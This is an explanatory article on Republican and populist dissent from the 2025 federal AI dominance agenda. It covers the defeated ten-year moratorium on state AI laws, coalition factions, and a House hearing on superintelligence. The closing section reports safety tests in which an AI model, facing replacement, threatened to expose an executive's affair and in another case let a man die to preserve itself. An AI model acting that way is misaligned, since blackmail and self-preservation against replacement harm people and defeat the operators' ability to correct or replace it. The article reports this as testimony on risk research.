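# Congressional and populist-right dissent from the federal AI dominance agenda in 2025

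## The federal AI dominance agenda and the factions in the Republican coalition

The AI dominance agenda is the Trump administration's policy of keeping the United States ahead of every other country in artificial intelligence through light regulation, fast building of data centres and power supply, and exports of American technology. President Donald Trump adopted the goal in January 2025, in his first week back in office. His advisers spent much of the year trying to remove rules that they thought hindered it, including state laws. Republican senators, governors and activists objected to parts of this programme. They helped remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, in a 99 to 1 Senate vote, and protested when Trump signed an executive order against such laws in December. Some joined Democrats on bills about AI risk. A few wanted the government to prohibit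 superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive tasks. Their reasons varied widely, and only some concerned the danger of AI itself.

### The agenda in its own documents

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told agencies to identify and undo any actions taken under President Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI that obstructed the new policy. He had revoked Biden's order three days earlier in a separate order, according to the statutory notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

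Vice President JD Vance promoted the policy at an international summit in Paris on 11 February, saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit. He made four main points, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025): American AI will remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry as it takes off, AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and its growth must create jobs for American workers. He allowed that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", but said that "focus matters". More than 60 countries signed a summit document, but the United States did not, as Adamson and Madhani reported in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (2025).

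The White House published the promised plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in July. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, a technology investor serving as special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser, signed the introduction. The plan proposes to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and spread American AI among allies. It says agencies should limit AI funding where a state's AI rules might make that funding less effective, and the Federal Communications Commission should examine whether state rules interfere with its own powers. But it also says the federal government should respect states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, and it does not specify who decides which laws are prudent. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, from an association of privacy professionals, interprets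 the provisions on states as a way to make them less willing to regulate, after the Senate had refused to block state regulation outright.

The plan also contains more about risk than its slogans suggest. In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, the administration concedes that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a research programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test the most advanced models for their use in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Research institutions with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. Most of these proposals concern people who might misuse AI,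 or systems too unpredictable for the armed forces to rely on. The government would test models in partnership with developers, and the plan proposes no power to block a dangerous model.

### The argument for light regulation

The administration argues that the United States is in a race to lead in AI. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio held that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. If they are right, a rule that delays American companies by a year does not give the world an extra year of safety, because Chinese developers do not have to wait. Accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible with few rules, apply the same argument to superintelligence. *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025) summarises their view that if superintelligence is inevitable, the United States had better reach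 it before an authoritarian rival does. On this view, American restraint would leave the danger in place and take away American influence over it.

Vance also argued that safety rules can protect the companies they are supposed to restrain, because a large company can absorb the cost of lawyers and compliance staff, while a start-up may not survive it. He said the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already lead the market. He gave the example of the European Union's data protection law, which imposes heavy costs on small European firms and has led some companies abroad to block European users. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, welcomed the speech as a break with earlier summits at which campaigners had tried to slow or pause AI development. In this account, each year of delay also postpones the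 new drugs, materials and industries that the plan's signatories expect from AI.

The same reasoning supports preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. A company that sells one model across the country would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, but a president needs statutory authority to do so by executive order.

None of this addresses catastrophic risk, meaning here the risk that AI itself causes mass death, human disempowerment or comparable harm, as distinct from harm to individual users. Sacks responded to concern about that risk on 9 August 2025 in a long social media post, which Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the next day. He argued against the "takeoff" scenario, which Fortune (2025) described as a runaway process in which one leading model suddenly reaches artificial general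 intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the full post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he reasoned that a self-improving model would pull away from its competitors. He said that the top models instead had similar benchmark scores, that companies kept overtaking one another with new releases, and that individual models were becoming specialised in areas such as coding or mathematics. He concluded that the takeoff prediction had failed.

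Sacks also argued that forecasts of mass unemployment were as overblown as forecasts of AGI, because models could not set their own objectives and people had to prompt them heavily and check the results. He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power that used "trust and safety" work for censorship, which would be harder to arrange with five strong American companies competing. He qualified these claims by noting that the race could change. The economics blog that reprinted his argument agreed that OpenAI's newly released GPT-5 did not support the extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian.

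The argument is good evidence against a single runaway model in the summer of 2025, but it supports less than Sacks claimed. Similar scores show that no company has a long lead, but not how fast the whole group is advancing, and five companies with comparable systems could each lose control of one. Competition might even tempt them to test less. People who expect takeoff only once AI can do most AI research would not have expected to see it by August 2025. The remark about prompting and checking described that summer's models and may not apply to later ones.

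Sacks later questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that he blamed hostility to AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". In January 2026 he argued that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). The August post remains the better statement of his case, because who funds a warning has no bearing on whether it is true.

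### Two maps of the coalition

Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, White House correspondent for the conservative Daily Signal, gave the fullest account of the Republican factions in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (2026). Mitchell identified four coalitions that compete for the president's attention.

The accelerationists have the most money and the best access. Sacks led them inside the White House, with Kratsios and the policy adviser Sriram Krishnan. Their most prominent figure outside it is Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has backed a $100 million political committee that opposes strict AI rules. Krishnan was once a partner at the firm. Sacks left his post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's science council, Reuters reported. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, explained that Sacks's status as a special government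 employee limited him to 130 days of service, and named Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among the council's members. Krishnan left at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

Populists put workers ahead of corporate interests and distrust large technology companies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, speaks for them and argues that AI is closing off entry-level professional jobs to people in their twenties. Joe Allen, author of a book against transhumanism (the aim of using technology to surpass human biological limits), holds related views. Family and child-safety conservatives base their position on children's welfare and religious ideas of what a human being is. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wants religious communities to have a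 formal voice in AI policy. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, traces the whole dispute to a disagreement about whether people are purely material.

National security conservatives worry most about China. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, and this group clashed with the administration over sales of Nvidia's chips there. They could cite the Action Plan, which recommends denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. But not everyone Mitchell places in this camp wants strict rules at home. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, told her that the country needed to hold technology companies accountable without regulating so much that it lost to China.

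That makes the opposition looser than Mitchell makes it sound in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026), where she describes three coalitions "united against" the accelerationists. Most of the people she quotes by name criticize the accelerationists, and Andreessen's firm did not reply to her. Tim Estes, founder of a company that makes internet safety tools for children, told her that the three groups make up at least 80 per cent of Trump's base, but he cited no poll.

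In July 2025, after the moratorium's defeat, IAPP published a narrower classification that sorted Republicans in Congress into three groups. The first consisted of the two committee chairs who handle technology bills, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who both supported the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee exemplified the second group, the "kids-first purists", who put online protection for children ahead of other technology laws. The third group, the "would-be guardrail builders", included Representative Jay Obernolte of California and Senator Todd Young of Indiana. Its members favoured a moratorium because they hoped it would give Congress time to write federal rules, or push it to do so.

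The two classifications differ because Mitchell sorted people by what they want from the president, including activists who have no vote in Congress, while IAPP sorted legislators by what they wanted Congress to pass. Both include child safety. Mitchell's has no place for the guardrail builders, because in it restraining the states and regulating AI appear to be opposite aims. IAPP's has no separate group for populists or China hawks. Neither makes defenders of states' rights a separate faction, though IAPP mentions them as opponents of the moratorium and Mitchell mentions Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida as a critic of the December order. They should be a separate faction because a governor may defend a state's power to regulate AI without sharing the other factions' fears about it.

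### Why small factions counted

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats in 2025, and Democrats and the two independents who caucused with them held 47. Voters had elected 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats to the House, and vacancies and special elections changed the margin by a few seats during the year.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Republicans could not pass them without at least seven Democrats. The main exception is reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by simple majority if each provision is closely enough connected to the budget. Republicans used it for the large 2025 bill that originally included the moratorium. The vice president can break a tie in the Senate, so it takes four Republican senators to defeat a provision that every Democrat opposes. Three Republicans are enough in the House when every seat is filled. Dissenters therefore had the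 power to block provisions, but passing their own laws was much harder because they needed Democratic votes, floor time and usually the cooperation of committee chairs such as Cruz and Guthrie.

### Four kinds of objection

A Republican who votes against the administration on AI may have one or more of four objections. These objections are easiest to tell apart by the remedy that would satisfy the objector.

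An objection to federal override is about who makes the rules, so Congress can meet it by leaving state laws alone, and someone who holds it may want no AI regulation at all. People can also support state laws for other reasons. Allen wants states to "throw sand in the gears" of harmful AI, using state power to slow the companies down. Blackburn opposed the moratorium, arguing that Congress had not yet passed its own protections for children. She has since proposed a single federal rulebook, and would accept preemption if it came with sufficient protections.

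Harm to children comes from products already on the market, such as chatbots that families blame for their teenagers' suicides and software that makes sexual deepfakes. Age checks, safer design and a right to sue would largely meet this objection, and none requires slowing work on the most powerful models. Vance allowed for this concern in Paris when he distinguished between protecting a child from an online predator and policing what adults may read.

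The objection that AI will take jobs applies even when AI works as intended, and it grows stronger as the technology improves. The administration's two answers to it are in tension. Vance promised in Paris that AI would never replace human beings. The Action Plan repeats that AI will complement workers, but it also proposes rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI and a research hub to measure the effects.

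Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A person who fears this might ask for compulsory tests before release, a legal power to halt a dangerous system, or a ban on building superintelligence. Retraining and age checks would not address this fear, and a state's right to legislate would help only if the state used it to regulate such systems. Sacks meant to answer this objection with his argument about takeoff. Neither Mitchell nor IAPP found a Republican faction organised around it.

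## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and the 99–1 vote

The moratorium on state AI laws produced the first open fight among Republicans in Congress over the AI dominance agenda. House Republicans put it into Trump's budget bill in May 2025. Six weeks later the Senate voted to remove it, and even its Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted in favor.

### From a blog post to the House bill

The idea seems to have started with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" on AI rules in a May 2024 blog post, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. He took it to Congress's Joint Economic Committee the next month in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Thierer 2024). A year later, in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, he told a House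 subcommittee that American companies risked being squeezed between European regulation and the mandates of states such as California. He testified that a moratorium would give them "some breathing space" (quoted in R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*).

When the administration invited public comments on its Action Plan early in 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all asked for federal law to preempt state AI laws in some form. Google wanted a single national framework to replace them, and OpenAI wanted a voluntary one. TechNet, a trade group, suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing the most advanced models, to last until Congress adopted national standards. House Republicans went further than most of these requests by offering no federal rules.

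Their text would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, as quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. Automated decision systems included any computation that produces a score, classification or recommendation that materially influences or replaces a human decision. Because the text prohibited enforcement, it applied to existing laws as well as new ones.

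*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) sets out the moratorium's exceptions. States could keep laws whose main purpose was to help companies deploy AI, as well as laws that treated AI the same as other technology doing a comparable job. A state could therefore still punish an AI company for breaking a general privacy law, but it could not enforce a rule that required only companies using AI to carry out impact assessments.

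The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the provision on 14 May, and the full House passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it. On 3 June she admitted that she had not known the moratorium was in the 940-page bill. She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and promised to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it (Nguyen, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, The Verge).

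Greene's threat mattered because a single switched vote would have defeated the bill in May. In July, the House passed the Senate's version by a wider margin, 218 to 214. Greene would then have needed one other Republican to switch with her, which would have tied the vote and defeated the bill.

### A ban and a funding condition

Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, could not just copy the House text because reconciliation bills must comply with the Byrd rule, which keeps out provisions that are "extraneous" to the budget. Frazier and Thierer saw the main dangers in two of the rule's six tests, which exclude provisions that have no effect on federal spending or revenue and those whose effect is "merely incidental" to some other policy goal. Forbidding states to enforce their laws costs the Treasury nothing. If the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found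 the moratorium extraneous, its supporters would need 60 votes to keep it. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who favoured one national standard, told Fortune (2025) in May that he was unsure the ban could survive Senate procedure.

Cruz's solution, released on 5 June, was to make the moratorium a condition of federal funding. His text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which gives states grants to extend internet access to places that lack it. To receive a share, states would have to agree to stop enforcing AI laws.

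Under a funding condition, Congress offers money on certain terms, and a state can refuse the money and keep its laws, an option it would not have under a direct ban. The pressure to accept depends on how much a state would lose by refusing, so senators spent most of June arguing about which money was at stake.

Cruz maintained that only the new $500 million was affected. His Senate Commerce Committee fact sheet, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, described the pause as "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". But the liberal Center for American Progress argued that the 5 June draft did not make the pause a condition of the grants, so the pause would bind every state directly for a decade.

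Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that Cruz had put all $42.45 billion of existing BEAD money at risk. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she used the example of Utah, which had a federal commitment of $317 million and already required businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with generative AI. In her reading, Utah could not pass that money on to broadband companies until it certified that it would not enforce such laws, even if it never sought money from the new fund.

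*The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, supported Cantwell's warning that existing grants were at risk, though it described a narrower mechanism. Bullock and Arnold agreed with Cruz that the basic condition covered only new money. But a separate clause let the Commerce Department take back grants from any state that was not complying, including grants made outside the new fund. A state that accepted part of the $500 million and then broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its old grant as well as the new money. The department might also be able to impose the AI condition on a state that had refused the new money, by withdrawing its old grant for poor performance and reissuing it with the condition attached. Companies could probably also sue without waiting for the department to act.

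On 21 June the parliamentarian ruled that the moratorium complied with the Byrd rule. Vance and Senator John Cornyn of Texas had both expected it to fail, according to Obsolete. Within days the parliamentarian reopened the question and advised Cruz to rewrite the text, and a new version appeared on 27 June (Center for American Progress, 2025). Bullock (2025, *The AI moratorium*) concluded that a state could now clearly avoid the moratorium by refusing its share of the $500 million. A state that took the money still put its whole BEAD grant at risk. If Congress had divided the $500 million among the states in the same proportions as the BEAD money, each dollar a state accepted would have put about $85 of its existing BEAD grant at risk.

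The rewrite also weakened the reason for a moratorium, because New York and California, the states supporters had complained about most, could easily refuse the new broadband money and keep regulating. Poor and rural states, many of them Republican, would find it hard to turn down. Montana and New York were due to receive similar BEAD grants, but Obsolete calculated that Montana's was worth 22 per cent of its state budget and New York's 0.3 per cent.

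### The case for a moratorium

Supporters mainly argued that fifty different sets of rules would be a burden. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Moreno told Fortune, pointing out that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, nearly all of them in state legislatures. They cited pending bills in New York and Illinois, each with its own reporting requirements and outside audits. Two such laws might be bearable, they argued, but the costs of more would add up, especially for small companies. A network of start-ups made the same complaint in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee’s AI*, calling the patchwork of state rules a complete barrier to entry.

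Cruz's fact sheet also included the administration's argument that the United States could lose its lead in the race with China unless Congress stopped individual states from setting the rules for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sacks made the same case in public.

Supporters also argued that the moratorium would not leave people unprotected, because general laws on fraud, discrimination, privacy and defective products would still apply to AI. Frazier and Thierer cited two precedents from the early internet: a 1996 law that stopped states from blocking competition in telecommunications, and a 1998 law against state taxes on internet access. They argued that in both cases Congress limited the states without creating a new regulatory regime in their place.

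These precedents are weaker than they look. The 1996 law covered an industry that already had a federal regulator, and the 1998 law dealt with one kind of tax. The moratorium would have covered nearly every law written specifically for AI, in a field with no federal regulator of its own.

The patchwork argument is also weak, because companies can usually deal with differing state rules by following the strictest. The journalist behind Obsolete asked supporters to name state AI laws that contradict each other, so that a company could not obey both. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that backed the moratorium, replied that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI. Those definitions are inconsistent, which does cost small companies money because they have to find out which ones cover their products, but Chilson's reply did not identify two laws that a company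 could not both obey. As for China, it regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and Obsolete noted that this had not stopped Chinese developers from closing much of the gap.

### The case against it

Marsha Blackburn based her opposition on Congress's record. She told the Senate that Congress had shown it "cannot legislate on emerging technology". It had not passed an online privacy law or several AI bills she mentioned, including the NO FAKES Act and the COPIED Act. States had passed laws to protect children online and performers' names, voices and likenesses. Blocking those laws before Congress had written its own would remove the only protection people had.

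Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the *New York Times* that the moratorium would leave states unable to act, with no national policy to fall back on. Some supporters of preemption had once accepted this point. Jay Obernolte, who became one of the moratorium's main backers in the House, told a conference in February 2025, "We can't preempt something with nothing".

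The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, had the best reply. It argued that as long as states are legislating, members of Congress can say the system is working and avoid hard decisions. A moratorium, it said, would take away that excuse and put pressure on them to write a federal law.

This might work if everyone affected wanted a federal law, but a company that prefers no rules would have had ten years without them and a strong reason to lobby against anything that ended that period. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who has written several technology laws, had already complained that companies which ask for federal rules also make them impossible to pass. Congress's failure to pass a privacy law is inconclusive evidence, because states were free to pass their own throughout that time.

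Republicans outside Washington gave more practical reasons. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI-related harm. She told Transformer that the moratorium would undo the law and that her legislature would not meet again for two years (*How MAGA learned to love AI safety*). She wrote to Cruz and Cornyn asking them to remove the provision. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, said that many other industries already cope with different state and local rules (Associated Press, *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State*, 2025).

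By the end of June, 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general had also opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell. Nguyen put the number of attorneys general at 37. The attorneys general, from both parties, warned that it would cancel laws against AI-generated explicit images, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. The committee's earlier *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025) listed 260 state lawmakers and a coalition of 140 civil-society organisations among the opponents. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation also opposed the moratorium.

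Republican resistance was much smaller in the Senate. Blackburn wrote to the majority leader, John Thune, asking him to drop the provision, and Rand Paul of Kentucky and Josh Hawley reportedly signed her letter. Hawley had vowed on Steve Bannon's programme to remove it from the bill, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida had expressed concern without promising to vote against it.

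### The five-year deal

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and listed kinds of state law that could survive, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image or voice. Blackburn agreed partly because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Politico, as cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

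The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), listed these laws as examples of "generally applicable" laws that states could still enforce, but required them to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it. That condition would have been hard to meet, because a law written to stop AI from doing something will nearly always burden AI more than other technology.

That evening the Institute for Law & AI published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), which tested the text against Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a law protecting recording artists that Blackburn particularly wanted to keep. Almost the whole burden of that law falls on AI companies, so they could argue that it was disproportionate and therefore blocked. The burden test could be read as applying only to the last item in the list, court-made common law. Arnold and Bullock thought this reading unlikely,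 because a comma separated the test from the list and because common law is too general to single out AI. Even if a court eventually agreed with Blackburn, states would first have to defend their laws against companies' lawsuits. The deal she had made probably gave up the laws she was trying to protect.

### Monday, 30 June

At eight the next morning, Mike Davis called Bannon. Davis runs the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, and is close enough to Trump to text him. He asked for the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*, because he considered the compromise worse than the original. Bannon told Nguyen that until then he had assumed a deal Blackburn accepted must be good enough for populists.

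Davis, Bannon and their guests spent hours telling viewers to call their senators and oppose what they called "AI amnesty" for large technology companies. Davis later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with Senate offices. Bannon also spoke to Blackburn directly and promised her his audience's support if she withdrew. Advocacy groups sent the legal analysis to Senate leaders.

Around six in the evening, Bannon announced on air that Blackburn had dropped the deal, though a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported it. Two hours later she confirmed Bannon's account. She said in a statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (Insurance Journal, 2025). At nine, she and Cantwell filed an amendment to strike the whole section. Susan Collins of Maine then joined them, and the Congressional Record also lists Lisa Murkowski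 of Alaska as a cosponsor.

Sources dispute how much of this was Davis and Bannon's doing. Republican staff and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, largely confirmed that account. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer gave much of the credit to the legal analysis and the groups that built the coalition, but also noted the calls from Bannon and Davis.

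Blackburn's explanation suggests that the legal analysis swayed her more than the calls did. She told the Senate that there were problems with the language and that she regretted not finding a compromise to protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general. But she probably wouldn't have credited a podcast in a Senate speech even if it had influenced her. The analysis gave her a reason to leave the deal, and the calls made it harder to stay. Both reached her on the same day, so there is no good way to separate their effects.

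A public endorsement from Trump could still have saved the provision by giving Republicans a reason to keep supporting it. Cruz told the Senate that the president had called the compromise "terrific" in a private conversation on Sunday night, and lobbyists heard that an endorsement was coming at 1 a.m. Davis had been texting Trump and calling his staff to ask him to stay neutral, while Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz pressed him to back the provision. Trump made no statement. Davis sees this as his success, but Trump also wanted the whole bill passed by 4 July and had little to gain from a public quarrel over one section.

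### Record vote 363

The amendment reached the floor at about four in the morning on 1 July, during the vote-a-rama, the series of amendment votes before the Senate passes a reconciliation bill. Cruz called up the compromise and said that it would have passed easily if "the other side" had not backed out. He said that Communist China, California governor Gavin Newsom and teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten were among those who hated the moratorium. He then withdrew the compromise. Because many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", he suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted.

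Blackburn asked for a roll call, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium (record vote 363). Cruz voted to strike it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* recorded that the Senate passed the budget bill 51 to 50 later that day, with Vance breaking the tie, and that Trump signed it on 4 July. Greene celebrated in a post quoted in The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025): "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now."

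All 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike the moratorium, so opponents needed only four Republicans to reach 51. On Monday morning, only Hawley and Paul were expected to break with their party, which left opponents two votes short. Blackburn's withdrawal gave them 50 votes, and Collins made it 51.

After that, a Republican who liked the moratorium had little reason to vote for it. Suppose a senator values keeping it at *b* and expects a recorded vote for it to do political harm *c* at home. If *p* is the chance that this one vote decides the result, voting to keep the moratorium is worthwhile only when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. On Monday morning the count was close and *p* was large enough to matter. By four the next morning *p* was practically zero, so even a little political harm was reason enough to vote against the moratorium. Many senators expected more than a little,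 since they would have been voting against their own governor or attorney general after a day of angry telephone calls.

Chilson, who had supported the moratorium, said party leaders intended a 100 to 0 vote to reunite Republicans before the vote on the whole bill and to signal that the tally did not reflect the real level of support. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a commentary by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted and accepted his account. Cruz's request for a voice vote suggests that he had given up and wanted to spare his colleagues a recorded choice. He did not explain his own vote on the floor, but voting against the amendment would have made little sense after he had proposed adopting it without a count.

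The 52 Republican votes to strike are poor evidence of populist power, although Nguyen presented them as a display of it. The populists showed their strength when they helped bring about the fourth Republican defection, and most of the other 48 Republican votes came from senators who could no longer change the result. Chilson called the outcome "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents.

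Tillis did not speak in the debate. Mowshowitz wrote that Tillis was voting against all amendments on principle. The roll calls just before and after are consistent with this, since Tillis voted no on four Democratic proposals and on one from Mike Lee, a Utah Republican. But nearly every Republican opposed the Democratic proposals, and 79 senators voted against Lee's, so these votes are weak evidence for Mowshowitz's explanation. Tillis had announced his retirement on Sunday and said that it gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes". The Daily Caller News Foundation printed that remark beside its report of the vote, but Tillis was talking about leaving the Senate, not about AI.

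### What the Republican senators objected to

Public statements and letters give a better estimate of Republican opposition than the roll call does. Blackburn, Hawley and Paul opposed the moratorium before the deal, and Collins and Murkowski signed on to the amendment against it. That makes five of 53 Republican senators, or seven with Cramer and Scott, who had only expressed concern. The true number was probably somewhat higher, because senators can object privately to their leaders. Davis claimed on Monday night that more than three Republicans were opposed and that the dam was breaking.

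None of the seven is on record as opposing the moratorium because AI might cause a catastrophe. Blackburn talked about children, artists and the failures of Congress. A political consultant who advised the opponents told Obsolete that some Republican critics in Congress, like Hawley, disliked special treatment for large technology companies, while others cared about states' rights. The Markup reported that the Republican dissenters' arguments concerned deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Mowshowitz, who worries about catastrophe and welcomed the moratorium's defeat, found that hardly anyone had mentioned catastrophic risk.

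In the House, Greene made an argument about the future power of AI, which most of her colleagues did not. She wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. In another post she argued that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, so tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous. She wanted states to keep their authority, but she did not ask them to use it against any particular danger.

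Transformer guessed that a moratorium limited to state laws on extreme risks would have passed. The model for such laws was California's SB 1047, which would have made the largest AI developers guard against catastrophe and which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Sunday compromise is the best evidence for this guess. In June, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which would require developers of powerful models to conduct safety tests and risk assessments. Under the compromise, a state that took the broadband money could not have enforced a law like that for five years. Blackburn accepted those terms for a day, then rejected them, citing the protection of children, creators and conservatives. Hawley and Paul never accepted them, but without Blackburn the moratorium's opponents had only 49 votes.

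## Superintelligence in a House hearing and in the 2026 defence act

Catastrophic risk hardly came up in the fight over the moratorium, but members of both parties raised it at a House hearing six days before the Senate vote. By the end of the year Congress had ordered the Pentagon to plan for artificial general intelligence. In 2026 one of the Republicans at the hearing backed a bill that would let the government shut down AI models.

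The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which investigates but cannot advance bills, held the hearing on 25 June 2025. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, spoke of "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre and did not mention superintelligence. The committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists eight Republicans and eight Democrats as present. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

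### What the witnesses said

Mahnken came closest to the administration's position. His *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) described a long competition that the United States could lose either by letting China take its data and inventions or by giving in to its own fears and slowing down. He did not discuss superintelligence or loss of control.

Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told the committee that the country was in two races. One was an ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage, which he said America should try to win through deregulation, faster military adoption and tighter control of its technology. The other was a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure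 that risk. He said the government should consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

Beall was blunter in writing than in speech. He compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and suggested that the two countries might need a treaty (Beall, 2025). When he spoke, he left out the quoted sentence and talked about "guardrails" instead of a treaty.

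Clark held that winning was necessary but not sufficient. He expected "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. He warned that people could misuse such systems and that the systems could do things their creators never intended. To illustrate the second danger, he described a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 work as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. In some runs Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested, though only in extreme, artificial situations. He concluded that America could manage this risk at home but not in China.

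### What members asked

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, which he said showed a rogue AI army that had "broken loose from human control". He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and promised a bill requiring AGI to follow human values and laws. He then pressed Clark about another Anthropic test, in which a model could avoid being replaced by letting a man die. Clark first replied that the company studied extreme cases, but when asked again he confirmed that the model had chosen to save itself.

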